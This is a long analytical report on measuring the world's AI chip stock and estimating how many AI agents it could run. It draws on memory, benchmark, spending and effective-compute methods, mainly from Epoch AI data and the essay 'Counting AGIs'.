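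Other makers disclose less. To estimate the number of Google's TPUs, Epoch AI divides its estimate of what Google pays Broadcom by a price per chip, calculated as the cost of the parts plus Broadcom's margin. It is least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips. For a given chip and quarter, the upper end of most of its 90% intervals is about twice the lower end. Independent errors partly cancel in a world total, but an error in the price of a best-selling Nvidia chip would not.

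The database leaves out several smaller chipmakers, including Groq, Cerebras and Microsoft. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by value, so other makers cannot have built many chips that need it. This check would miss chips that don't use such memory. The memory figure also limits how far Epoch AI can have undercounted the four companies' own chips. If they had built much more than a tenth above its estimate, they would have needed more memory than the industry produced.

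Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its total, but the error is small because the stock grows so fast. If the stock multiplies by 2.6 every year, chips sold more than three years ago make up 1/2.6³ of it, or about 6%. Even if every chip failed after three years, only that 6% of the total would be overcounted. Epoch AI thinks most chips last between three and six years.

Growth has slowed since the first rush to buy H100s. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI reports that the capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total stock grew 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. If the 15 million figure describes the end of 2025, growth at that rate would have brought the stock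 to about 24 million by mid-2026. Additions are now large compared with the total stock a short time earlier. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100s, in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Measuring chips by memory bandwidth gives a different total and a different growth rate. Epoch AI multiplied chip sales by each chip's memory bandwidth and got 68 to 75 million terabytes per second for all the chips shipped. An H100 has a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, so the total is equivalent to 20 to 22 million H100s. The hardest part of the estimate was separating the H100 from the H200, because Nvidia reports them together and the H200 has 76% more memory. Epoch AI modeled the changeover between them by fitting a curve to six pieces of evidence, including press reports on inventories and a US export rule that tied sales in China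 to sales at home. It found that total bandwidth grew 4.0 to 4.5 times a year, faster than Emberson's figure of 3.3 for arithmetic. Some of that difference may not be real, because the two series may start on different dates.

### Sold, owned, used, and used for inference

The same chip can appear in three of Epoch AI's databases, sometimes under different companies. If Google rents a TPU to Anthropic, for example, the sales data list it as a Google chip, the ownership data assign it to Google, and the data on users assign it to Anthropic. All three entries are correct, but adding them together would count the chip three times.

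The sales data cover chips delivered and ready to install, some of which wait months for a building or a power supply. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. A developer also cannot necessarily use its parent company's chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that Google rents out much of its capacity or assigns it to parts of the business other than its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

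Estimates of chip use are less certain than estimates of chip sales, because developers rarely say which chips they have. Epoch AI often has to infer a developer's chips from their electricity supply or the developer's spending, then runs a simulation that repeatedly draws each uncertain quantity at random. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents during 2025, reaching about a ninth of the world total of 15 million. It is much less clear who uses the rest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* suggests that it may go to smaller developers of language models, companies that run freely downloadable models, and systems for other purposes such as robotics, biology and recommending videos.

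Even within a developer's own fleet, only some chips run agents. The 1.7 million covers research, training and inference, and Epoch AI does not break that figure down by use. If OpenAI used half for inference, a guess made only to illustrate the arithmetic, 850,000 H100-equivalents would be available to serve customers and staff. Using the 15 million as the capacity for running OpenAI's agents would then overstate it by a factor of about 18.

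### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI added the Inference Performance Index, which is designed to compare chips for running agents. It accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as operations per second (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*).

Agents strain memory because their sessions are long. A language model stores intermediate results for every token in a session to avoid reprocessing the whole session each time it writes another token. This store, the KV cache, grows as an agent reads files and collects the output of its tools. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, operators have to move parts of the cache to slower memory when the fast memory fills up, and they try to send each new request to the chips that already hold that session's cache.

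The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once. In the modelled workload, each request has about 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to a Russian news report on the index, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. Cached tokens therefore make up more than 99% of the total, and storing and fetching them is a larger part of the chip's work than the arithmetic for the new ones. The index also gives chips credit for supporting shorter number formats.

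By this measure, one GB300 is worth 8 H200s, although on the data sheets it has only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed, twice the memory and 1.7 times the bandwidth. These advantages compound, and a simplified example shows one way this can happen. Suppose a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A standard server with 8 H200s has 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 128 for sessions once the model is loaded, or 16 per chip. GB300s usually come in racks of 72 that work as one unit, with 72 × 288 = 20,736 gigabytes. Loading the same model leaves 19,736, or 274 per chip. Each GB300 therefore has 17 times as much memory for sessions as each H200, although its total memory is only twice as large.

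With a model of 200 gigabytes, the same calculation gives 116 and 285 gigabytes per chip, a ratio of only 2.5. A chip's weight for inference depends on the model it runs. NVIDIA has published figures that fit this pattern, although they are a vendor's best cases. A GB300 rack running DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers set during training), produced up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as an H200 server running the same model. With Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the rack produced up to 80 times as much.

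Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applied the index to the chip-sales data and found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. The Russian report gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. This interval covers uncertainty about how many chips of each type were sold, but not the possibility that the index weights the chips wrongly, which is probably the larger risk.

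Most of the difference between 4.6 and 2.6 comes from Blackwell chips. They account for about 73% of the index but 50% of peak operations, so they add 2.7 times as much agent capacity per peak operation as the rest of the stock ((73/50) ÷ (27/50)). The B300 and GB300 alone account for 47% of the index, and Google's TPU v7 accounts for about 14%.

Epoch AI checked the model against measurements on Kimi K3, where a GB300's actual throughput was about half the calculated figure. If all the other chips also fall short by half, the ratios don't change, including the 8 and the 4.6. If only the B300 and GB300 do, a GB300 is worth 4 H200s, and the index for mid-2026 drops from 100 to about 76. The index a year earlier was 100/4.6 = 21.7, so growth would fall to about 3.5 times, or slightly more after the same correction to the few GB300s already sold by then. This is outside the published interval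 but still well above 2.6, so the conclusion that agent capacity grew faster than arithmetic would still hold.

The GB300's lead is far larger in other measurements. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a benchmark in which a GB300 sustained 41 times as many simultaneous agents as an H200. Results in such tests depend heavily on how chips are grouped and how fast each user's answer must arrive. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the B200, running DeepSeek R1, produced 941 tokens per second in an 8-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack. In Nvidia's MLPerf table, however, the larger grouping has no advantage for that model. The GB300 racks produce about 8,700 tokens per second per chip, and an 8-chip server of the closely related B300 produces about 8,800. The tests presumably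 had different response-speed requirements, since large groups of chips help most when each user needs a fast answer.

Software can matter even more than hardware. Wing VC reports that AMD's MI355X chip served one model at 192 tokens per second in February 2026 and at 3,660 in May, after programmers made three changes to the software that runs it. The index deliberately ignores software maturity, so a chip's weight is steadier than a benchmark result and does not jump nineteenfold in three months. But the weight reflects what a chip could do under good conditions, which can be far from what it does in a given month.

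*The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* raises a related objection to any list of fixed weights. Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform runs the two phases of inference, reading the input and writing the output, on different sets of chips. This lets operators get more out of their hardware without any change in a chip's peak speed or bandwidth. The right weight for a chip therefore depends on how it is combined with other chips, which a sales database doesn't record.

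Growth in the index will probably slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year before, and if sales keep growing at that pace, growth of the whole stock will gradually fall from 4.6 times a year towards 3.3. The next generation of chips is also a smaller improvement in Epoch AI's model, where the coming VR200 is worth about 2.2 GB300s, while a GB300 is worth about eight H200s. Nvidia advertises up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt for the VR200's generation, but at the demanding speed of 160 tokens per second for each user.

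### Which yardstick for which job

For training, the best simple measure of a chip is its peak operations per second in the number format the developer uses. Training processes large batches of text together, so a chip can use each number it fetches from memory many times, and arithmetic speed is usually the main limit. The largest training runs also need fast links between chips, which peak speed does not capture. Peak speed is also less suitable for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, because much of the computing goes into running the model.

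For running agents, the Inference Performance Index is a better choice, and a measurement on the actual model is better still. Where neither exists, memory bandwidth is a reasonable substitute for comparing chips within one generation, but it misses the gains from grouping. A count based on peak operations per second can overstate or understate how fast the capacity for running agents grew. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which covers older chips, found that speed doubled every 2.3 years while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four, so for that period the count would tend to overstate growth. For the year to mid-2026, it understates growth by almost half.

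A company that both trains models and runs agents should convert its chips separately for each kind of work. Suppose it owns 80,000 H200s and 10,000 GB300s. If it trains on the H200s and runs agents on the GB300s, it has the equivalent of 80,000 H200s for each. If it swaps them, it still has 80,000 for agents but only about 25,000 for training.

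## Estimating how many agents the chips can run

To convert a chip count into a number of agents, an analyst has to estimate how much of a chip each agent uses. The estimate can start from arithmetic speed, memory, test results or money. These methods can give answers that differ by a factor of twenty for the same model on the same chip.

### Operations and memory

The oldest method divides the operations that the chips can perform each second by the operations that one agent needs:

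$$N = \frac{C \times u}{2P \times r}$$

C is the chips' peak speed, and u is the share of it they reach in practice. P is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and r is the number of tokens each agent processes per second. The formula includes a 2 because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an early estimate this way, which *Counting AGIs* reconstructs. He inferred OpenAI's computing capacity from GPT-4's training run, which he estimated took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ a second. He also estimated that the model had 5 × 10¹¹ parameters and so needed 10¹² operations per token. The same chips could therefore process 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at 10 tokens a second each.

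DeepSeek V4 Pro uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so the formula gives 98 billion operations per token. A GB300, a recent chip, can perform 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, enough for 51,000 tokens. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, one chip could run about 1,000 agents. But the formula ignores memory, which usually runs out first when sessions are long.

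Much of that memory goes to the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for each session. Each layer of the model adds lists of numbers called keys and values to the cache for every token in the session. Sessions on the same chips can share one copy of the model, but each needs its own cache. In a hypothetical model with 60 layers, each storing 8 keys and 8 values of 128 one-byte numbers per token, the cache takes up 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 bytes, or about 123 kilobytes, per token. A session of 100,000 tokens then needs about 12 gigabytes.

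The memory method subtracts the model from the available memory and divides the rest among the sessions:

$$N = \frac{M - W}{k \times L}$$

M is the total fast memory of a group of chips, W is the memory the model takes up, k is the cache per token, and L is the average number of tokens in a session.

Tests by SemiAnalysis allow an estimate of k for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) ran the model on a server with eight B300 chips and on one with eight B200s. The B300 server has 768 gigabytes more memory and had room for about 43 million tokens of cache, compared with 22 million on the B200 server. If all the extra memory went to the cache, each token takes up 768 gigabytes / 21 million, or about 37 kilobytes. The B300 server was running 384 sessions when its cache was nearly full, so the average session had about 112,000 tokens and used about 4 gigabytes.

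That is 48 sessions per chip, compared with 1,000 from the operations formula. The result depends heavily on session length. The B300 server's cache would hold the following numbers of sessions per chip at other lengths.

| Average session | Where the length comes from | Sessions per B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 27,000 tokens | Mean input in the AA-AgentPerf benchmark | 199 |
| 112,000 tokens | SemiAnalysis' test of the B300 server | 48 |
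| 262,000 tokens | Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index | 21 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | Longest session the AgentX benchmark allows | 5 |

Operators can exceed this limit by moving part of the cache to the server's ordinary memory. The B200 server, running 196 sessions, had only 73% of the cached tokens it needed in fast memory and nearly 20% in ordinary memory. The B300 server had 91% and 1.4%. Moving more of the cache out makes room for more sessions, but each one waits longer. Memory use also depends on the model's design. Some layers of Qwen3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, store a fixed amount however long the session gets, so a long session takes less memory than it would in a conventional model of the same size.

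### What the serving benchmarks measure

A serving benchmark avoids most of this theory. Testers load a real model onto real chips, replay recorded work and see how many sessions the system can keep up with. The total for a mixed stock of chips is then

$$N = \sum_i n_i \times a_i(v, L)$$

where n_i is the number of chips of type i and a_i is the number of sessions each one sustained at a required speed v and a session length L.

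For example, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* puts the world's stock at the end of 2025 at 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s. If each GB200 holds as many DeepSeek V4 Pro sessions as a B200 in SemiAnalysis' servers (24.5), and each GB300 as many as a B300 (48), together they could run 119 million agents. This estimate depends on the testers' choices about speed, session length and the kind of work.

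AA-AgentPerf comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware. Its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* says that three open models produced the recordings by fixing problems in public code repositories. Each simulated agent sends a request, waits for the reply, pauses for up to five seconds to imitate a running tool, and sends the next request. Inputs range from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens. The test set is private so that chip makers can't tune their systems to it.

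Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) defined capacity as the largest number of agents a system could serve while meeting a given speed standard. It set three standards for DeepSeek V4 Pro: 20 tokens a second with the first token within 10 seconds, 60 tokens a second with the first within 5 seconds, and 180 tokens a second with the first within 3 seconds. Three-quarters of requests had to reach the required tokens per second, and 95% had to receive their first token in time. The test doubled the number of agents until the system missed a target, then searched for the exact limit.

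The headline result was agents per megawatt, but the megawatt covers only the AI chips and their memory. A data center drawing one megawatt would run fewer agents than the figure suggests, because it also has to power other processors, the network and the cooling. NVIDIA advertises up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt on the GB300 as on the older H200 at the fastest of the three standards. But NVIDIA's engineers configured the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis' staff set up the H200 and warned that it might have more room for improvement.

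AgentX, the SemiAnalysis benchmark, uses longer sessions. It began with 393 recordings of SemiAnalysis staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The testers removed the content but kept the lengths, the timing and the pattern of repeated text. In the DeepSeek tests, the median request had 88,000 input tokens, and one in a hundred had more than 675,000. The median reply was 413 tokens. The recordings also include agents launching several short-lived helpers. Each helper has an empty cache to fill, which can slow down the system for everyone else.

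Neither benchmark represents all AI work, because both cover only coding. AgentX is probably closer to how professionals use agents now, since its recordings are of people doing their jobs with a leading product. But those people all work at one firm, whose staff may be unusually heavy users.

AA-AgentPerf also keeps every simulated agent busy for the whole test. Interactive sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to reply. If an operator moved the caches of waiting sessions to cheaper memory, the same chips could keep several times as many sessions open as in the benchmark, but no more of them could work at once.

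### More agents or faster ones

A count of agents means little without their speed, because sessions on the same chip share its memory bandwidth. To generate one token for every session, the chip has to read the model from memory once and each session's cache once. An added session shares the same read of the model, but the chip also has to read its cache, so every session's next token takes longer.

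Take a simplified chip with a GB300's 288 gigabytes of memory and 8,000 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. It runs a model of 100 gigabytes, all of which it needs for each token, and every session has a cache of 4 gigabytes. With n sessions, each step takes

$$t = \frac{100 + 4n}{8{,}000} \text{ seconds}$$

| Sessions | Time per step | Speed of each session | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 ms | 77 tokens/s | 77 tokens/s |
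| 8 | 16.5 ms | 61 tokens/s | 485 tokens/s |
| 20 | 22.5 ms | 44 tokens/s | 889 tokens/s |
| 47 | 36.0 ms | 28 tokens/s | 1,306 tokens/s |

The chip's memory is full at 47 sessions. The chip can run 47 agents if users accept 20 tokens a second, but only 8 if they need 60. It cannot reach 180 tokens a second even for one user. To reach that speed, an operator would have to spread the model over several chips, so that each had less to fetch at every step.

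The chip with 47 agents produces 2.7 times as much text as the one with 8, so a company that sells tokens by the million will want to fill its chips with agents. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMAX AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* makes the same point about serving many users at once. A company that needs an urgent fix to its software may prefer a few fast agents. Quilici and colleagues consider a wait of more than 5 to 10 seconds for the first token barely acceptable for a live service, but think slower settings can suit batch work and very long-running tasks.

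Analysts therefore have to account for speed in either the count or the weight. If 8 fast agents and 47 slow ones run the same model, a fast agent gets through 2.2 times as much text per hour, so an analyst could give it a weight of 2.2. The same problem affects forecasts such as Dean's million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, where dividing or multiplying by the speed greatly changes the population.

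### Working back from spending

Where the number of chips is secret, an analyst can start from a budget. The average number of agents running is annual spending on inference, S, divided by the 8,760 hours in a year and by the cost of an agent-hour, c:

$$N = \frac{S}{8{,}760 \times c}$$

Epoch AI's *Publications* page puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. If half of that pays for inference and a GB300 costs $4 an hour to rent, both illustrative guesses, the inference budget covers about 571,000 chips running all year. That is enough for about 571,000 agents if each needs a whole chip. If 48 fit on a chip, as with DeepSeek V4 Pro in SemiAnalysis' test, an agent-hour costs about 8 cents and the budget covers 27 million agents.

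The method still depends on the number of agents per chip, but the analyst doesn't need to know which chips the company uses if rental prices reflect their performance. The estimate must use the cost of computing. The prices that developers charge customers also cover research, staff and profit, so using them would make the number of agents too low. Spending is most useful as a check on a count from hardware, since it can show whether anyone is paying for the agents that the chips could run.

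### Epoch AI's estimate for 2027

Epoch AI published the most prominent recent estimate in October 2026, in Jason Li's report *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* The report starts from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, because Epoch AI thinks its supply limits how many chips the industry can make. According to Li and Bye's summary, Li projected shipments of this memory for 2025 to 2027 and calculated how many GB300-equivalents they could supply. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes, so a billion gigabytes could supply about 3.5 million chips. He then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each could run.

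Starting from memory is useful because the analyst does not have to predict which company will sell which chip, and because memory limits both the number of chips and the number of sessions each can run. The estimate is still a maximum, because it assumes that all the memory goes into chips that are installed and running agents.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that the chips could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once (33 to 171 million before rounding) on frontier models, the most capable available. Running nonstop, these agents would supply the weekly hours of 140 to 720 million full-time workers. For Claude Fable 5 alone, the range is 30 to 60 million agents. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

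Figures reported elsewhere allow a rough check on Li's estimate of 1.9 billion agents. Suppose that the world had 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026. By the end of 2027 it would reach 101 million. A GB300 is equivalent to 2.53 H100s by 8-bit speed, so this stock would equal 40 million GB300s. At 48 sessions each, they could run 1.9 billion agents. The inputs are too rough to expect such close agreement, since the stock includes chips sold before 2025 and the calculation converts between chips by arithmetic speed instead of memory. But the result does suggest that Li's figure follows from ordinary assumptions about growth and how many sessions fit on a chip.

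On the same 40 million chips, the frontier range works out at 0.8 to 4.3 agents per chip. This range is harder to check because Anthropic does not release Fable 5. Outsiders can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and measure it, but only the companies that run Fable 5 can put it through AA-AgentPerf or AgentX. SemiAnalysis thinks Fable 5 has roughly as many parameters as Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion. That would make it less than twice the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, yet Epoch AI estimates that each Fable 5 agent takes up 32 to 63 times as much hardware. The rest of the difference could come from larger caches, more parameters in use per token, faster service or an error in the estimate.

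The choice between the two fleets shows why a count needs weights. They are alternatives, because both would fill the same chips. Let one DeepSeek agent have a weight of 1 and one frontier agent a weight of w. The two fleets are then equal in size when

$$w = \frac{1{,}900}{171} = 11 \quad \text{or} \quad w = \frac{1{,}900}{33} = 58$$

depending on which end of the frontier range is right.

| Weight of one frontier agent | Frontier fleet, low end | Frontier fleet, high end | DeepSeek fleet |
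|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw count) | 33 million | 171 million | 1.9 billion |
| 5 | 165 million | 855 million | 1.9 billion |
| 20 | 660 million | 3.4 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 100 | 3.3 billion | 17.1 billion | 1.9 billion |

The cheaper fleet is larger if the weight is below 11, and the frontier fleet is larger if it is above 58, whichever end of the range is right. Between those weights, the answer depends on how many frontier agents a chip can run. The weight could plausibly exceed 58 for difficult engineering, where the cheaper model might fail however many copies try. For sorting customer emails, the weight could be close to 1, and a company that used Fable 5 for the job would waste most of its chips.

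Li and Bye also estimate how much revenue such a fleet would generate. If only 20% of the computing served paying customers at current prices, their main estimate implies $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The upper figure is about twice the lower, as in the range for Fable 5. If the calculation uses that model, the 6 to 12 million agents serving paying customers would each bring in about $50 an hour.

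By contrast, Li and Bye project that leading developers' revenue will reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold annually. At $50 an hour, that pays for 2.3 million agents running nonstop, or 4% to 8% of the 30 to 60 million Fable 5 agents the hardware could support. Prices would have to fall, or demand grow much faster than it has, for customers to pay for most of that capacity. Developers will also use some of it for training and their own research.

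### The five methods of "Counting AGIs"

The 2024 essay *Counting AGIs* estimates how many copies of the first AGI its developer could run. It assumes that after training, the developer uses the same chips to run the system. If training took K operations over T seconds, those chips can perform K / T operations a second. Its methods differ mainly in how much computing they assume one AGI needs.

Method 1 assumes a fixed ratio, R, between the operations used for the whole of training and those used to produce one token. An AGI that must process r tokens a second to keep up with a person then needs r × K / R operations a second, and the population is

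$$N = \frac{K/T}{r \times K/R} = \frac{R}{T \times r}$$

K cancels out, so a training run a thousand times larger gives exactly the same number of AGIs. The essay calls this result curious and considers the method its least appealing. The answer also changes with the model that supplies the ratio. For GPT-3, training took about 900 billion times as many operations as producing one token, and for GPT-4 about 6 trillion times. (The essay prints the second ratio as 59.7 billion, but its population figures match the correct value.)

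Method 2 assumes that the computing needed per token stays the same as models improve, so ten times as much computing supports ten times as many AGIs. It starts from the use of ChatGPT in 2024, which the essay estimates at 26 million people a day, each receiving 15 replies of 2,000 tokens. That comes to 9 million tokens a second. Method 3 compares the chips with the human brain, using a research estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match a brain. Method 4 starts from the capabilities of chips.

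Method 5 allows for an AGI that needs more tokens than a person to do the same work, and the essay uses factors from 1 to 10,000. Its formula multiplies the computing each AGI needs by "capabilities per token", which would mistakenly give a higher count for a less capable model. The accompanying table is correct. A model with a capability per token of 0.01 needs 100 times as many tokens, so the same chips can replace only a hundredth as many people.

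The next table uses a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations over 100 days, about the largest that Epoch AI thought possible before 2030. The ranges come from the essay's four benchmarks for human speed, which run from 1.16 tokens a second for typing to 13.33 for Davidson's deliberately generous allowance. The results for methods 2 and 3 come from applying the essay's inputs to a run of this size.

| Method | Assumption | Number of AGIs |
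|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-3's ratio of training to inference | 7,800 to 90,000 |
| 1 | GPT-4's ratio | 52,000 to 600,000 |
| 1 | GPT-4's ratio, with a tenth of the parameters in use | 520,000 to 5.9 million |
| 2 | Cost per token stays at its 2024 level | 6 to 74 billion |
| 3 | One brain equals 10¹⁵ operations a second | 23 million |
| 5 | More tokens needed than a person | Any of the above, divided by 1 to 10,000 |

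The highest figure is more than nine million times the lowest, even though both assume the same training run and the same chips. Nearly all of the difference comes from the assumption about how much compute inference needs, and the human benchmarks account for only a factor of about 11. Epoch AI's later figures are a reason for caution about assuming that inference compute is flat. If they are right, the best models of 2026 need dozens of times as much hardware per agent as a cheaper model on sale at the same time, and an early AGI would probably also need a lot of hardware per agent.

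The essay counts only the chips used for one training run. One objection is that if each AGI earned more than its chips cost to rent, its developer would keep renting, and the limit would be the world's supply of chips. The essay replies that competitors would bid for the same chips and that governments might restrict access to them for security reasons. It also notes that if a company used only 10% of its computing for training, it could run ten times as many AGIs by using all of it for inference.

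OpenAI, one of the biggest users, had about a ninth of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025, so counting agents on all the world's chips instead of only OpenAI's multiplies the total by about nine. The multiple is larger if the starting point is the chips used for a single training run. The essay's assumption is reasonable for the first weeks after the system is ready, when the developer can only use the chips it already controls. Over several years it is much too narrow, because rivals who outbid the developer for chips would probably run capable agents of their own on them, and those agents belong in a count of the AI workforce whoever owns them.

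### Why token traffic is a poor substitute

Services already record token traffic for billing, but it can be a misleading measure of how much work agents do because it includes cached prompts, meaning text the model has already processed and can retrieve from the KV cache. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach many companies' models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens in August 2026, about five times the 1.4 trillion that people used. But over 85% of the agents' tokens were cached prompts. Without them, the agents' total falls to at most 1.1 trillion, which is less than the people's total, although some of the people's tokens were presumably cached as well.

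Agents produce so many cached tokens because each request includes the whole session so far. Suppose a session begins with 5,000 tokens of instructions and adds 1,000 with each request. After 100 requests it contains 105,000 different tokens, but the service has recorded 5.45 million tokens of input, 98% of them cached. Doubling the number of requests to 200 almost quadruples the input, to 20.9 million tokens.

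Total throughput in AA-AgentPerf has the same problem, because Artificial Analysis counts cached input tokens along with new ones. This doesn't distort comparisons between two systems running identical sessions, but it would be misleading to compare the total with throughput from short conversations, or to divide it by a human reading speed to get a number of workers.

Leaving out cached tokens creates the opposite error. They need little new arithmetic, but they take up memory, which often limits the number of agents. New input, cached input and output should therefore be separate figures. Even together, these figures don't give the number of agents running, because agents waiting for replies produce no tokens and a single agent stuck in a loop can produce millions.

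## Weighting generations by cost and by compute

A newer generation of models usually needs fewer resources than an older one to reach the same result, and a capability weight can be based on that saving. Researchers measure the saving either in computing operations, mostly to compare how developers train models, or in money, to compare what users get. Either figure must be converted before it can be used as an agent's weight.

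### Effective compute

As a formula, effective compute is training compute, C, times the factor for better algorithms, A:

$$E_t = C_t \times A_t$$

A equals 1 in the reference year. For later years, researchers estimate it from compute-equivalent gains. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the compute the old method needs to reach a given result S, divided by the compute the new method needs:

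$$G = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(S)}{C_{\text{new}}(S)}$$

If the old method needs 6 × 10²⁴ operations to reach a benchmark score and the new one needs 2 × 10²⁴, the efficiency gain is threefold. An early paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), notes that gains from hardware and from algorithms multiply. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations and a training run needs a third as many to reach the same score, the same budget covers 3.9 times as many runs.

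The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, if training a hypothetical 2023 model took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, training its 2026 successor would take 5³ = 125 times as many, or 2.5 × 10²⁷. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, the algorithmic factor A would be 3³ = 27, and the successor's effective compute would be 6.75 × 10²⁸ operations at 2023 algorithmic efficiency, or 3,375 times the older model's.

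The ratio of 3,375 describes how much 2023-style training it would take to produce the newer model. Abilities rise much more slowly than training compute, so it would be a mistake to count each instance of the newer model as 3,375 of the older one. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) draws on earlier findings that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as training compute grows. On such a curve, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about the same factor. If that factor were 3, a 3,375-fold increase would multiply the odds by 48. A model that got 10% of hard questions right would then get 84%, or 8.4 times as many. On easier questions, if it already got 50% right, it would get 98%, or about twice as many.

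### How fast algorithms improve

Published estimates of A differ mainly because they hold different results fixed.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it holds fixed | A after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3 | Accuracy in predicting text | 27 |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | About 6, range 1 to 50 | A capability score based on many benchmarks | 216, range 1 to 125,000 |
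| Informal analysis, December 2025 | 16 to 60 | A band of benchmark scores | 4,096 to 216,000 |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) derived the figure of 3 from a statistical analysis of hundreds of past models. Over ten years it would compound to a gain of about 59,000. Nobody observed a gain that large directly, because early researchers probably never trained the older kinds of model with very large amounts of compute. The paper warns that such long extrapolations ignore how an improvement's benefit depends on the size of the training run.

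The informal analysis tracked the smallest training run that had reached each band of scores. The median decline across bands was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Dropping some disputed models lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median unchanged. This measures catching up, meaning how little training compute developers need to reproduce performance that someone has already reached.

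The estimate may overstate how much algorithms have improved. Newer models are more likely to have been trained specifically for the benchmarks or on the questions themselves. Many have also been trained to reason at length before answering, which raises their scores but shifts some of the compute from training to running the model. The analysis also leaves out proprietary models whose training compute outsiders can't estimate well. If OpenAI's o1 reached a band before Grok 3, a later model from xAI, and needed less compute, including o1 would lower the starting point and make the decline less steep.

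Predicting text is less prone to these problems, but it is further from the work agents do. A training method can greatly improve a model's coding while barely changing how well it predicts an encyclopedia article. The range of 1 to 50 seems to fairly reflect what anyone knows about progress on benchmarks, and it is too wide to give a useful weight on its own.

### Gains that depend on scale

Even for a fixed result, the gain depends on the size of the model being trained. In experiments with LSTMs and transformers, Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the historical gains as the combined effect of individual improvements. They attribute 88% of the total, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to two changes whose benefit grows with scale. These are the switch from the LSTM to the transformer and the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, which changed how developers divide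 compute between a bigger model and more training text.

If the total gain is 10,000, or 10⁴, an 88% share on a logarithmic scale means that the two changes contribute a factor of 10³·⁵², or about 3,300, and everything else contributes a factor of 3. A university group whose models were too small to benefit from either change would have gained that factor of 3, which is 12% a year over a decade. At small scales, an older design can be more efficient than a transformer, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

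The 88% is based on an extrapolation, because Gundlach and colleagues did not train an LSTM with a 2023 frontier budget. Still, the direction of the effect is plausible, and it means a forecaster can't take a rate measured on the largest training runs and apply it to every model in a fleet. The effect also makes future gains depend on spending, so if developers stopped increasing the size of their training runs, A would probably grow more slowly.

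### Cheaper to train or cheaper to run

Effective compute usually measures training, while the size of the AI workforce depends on the cost of running models. A new recipe that cuts a model's training time from 90 days to 30 has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. But the finished model has the same number of parameters and the same cache per session, so a chip that held 48 sessions still holds 48. The recipe increases the workforce only indirectly, by freeing the training chips 60 days early so the developer can run agents on them.

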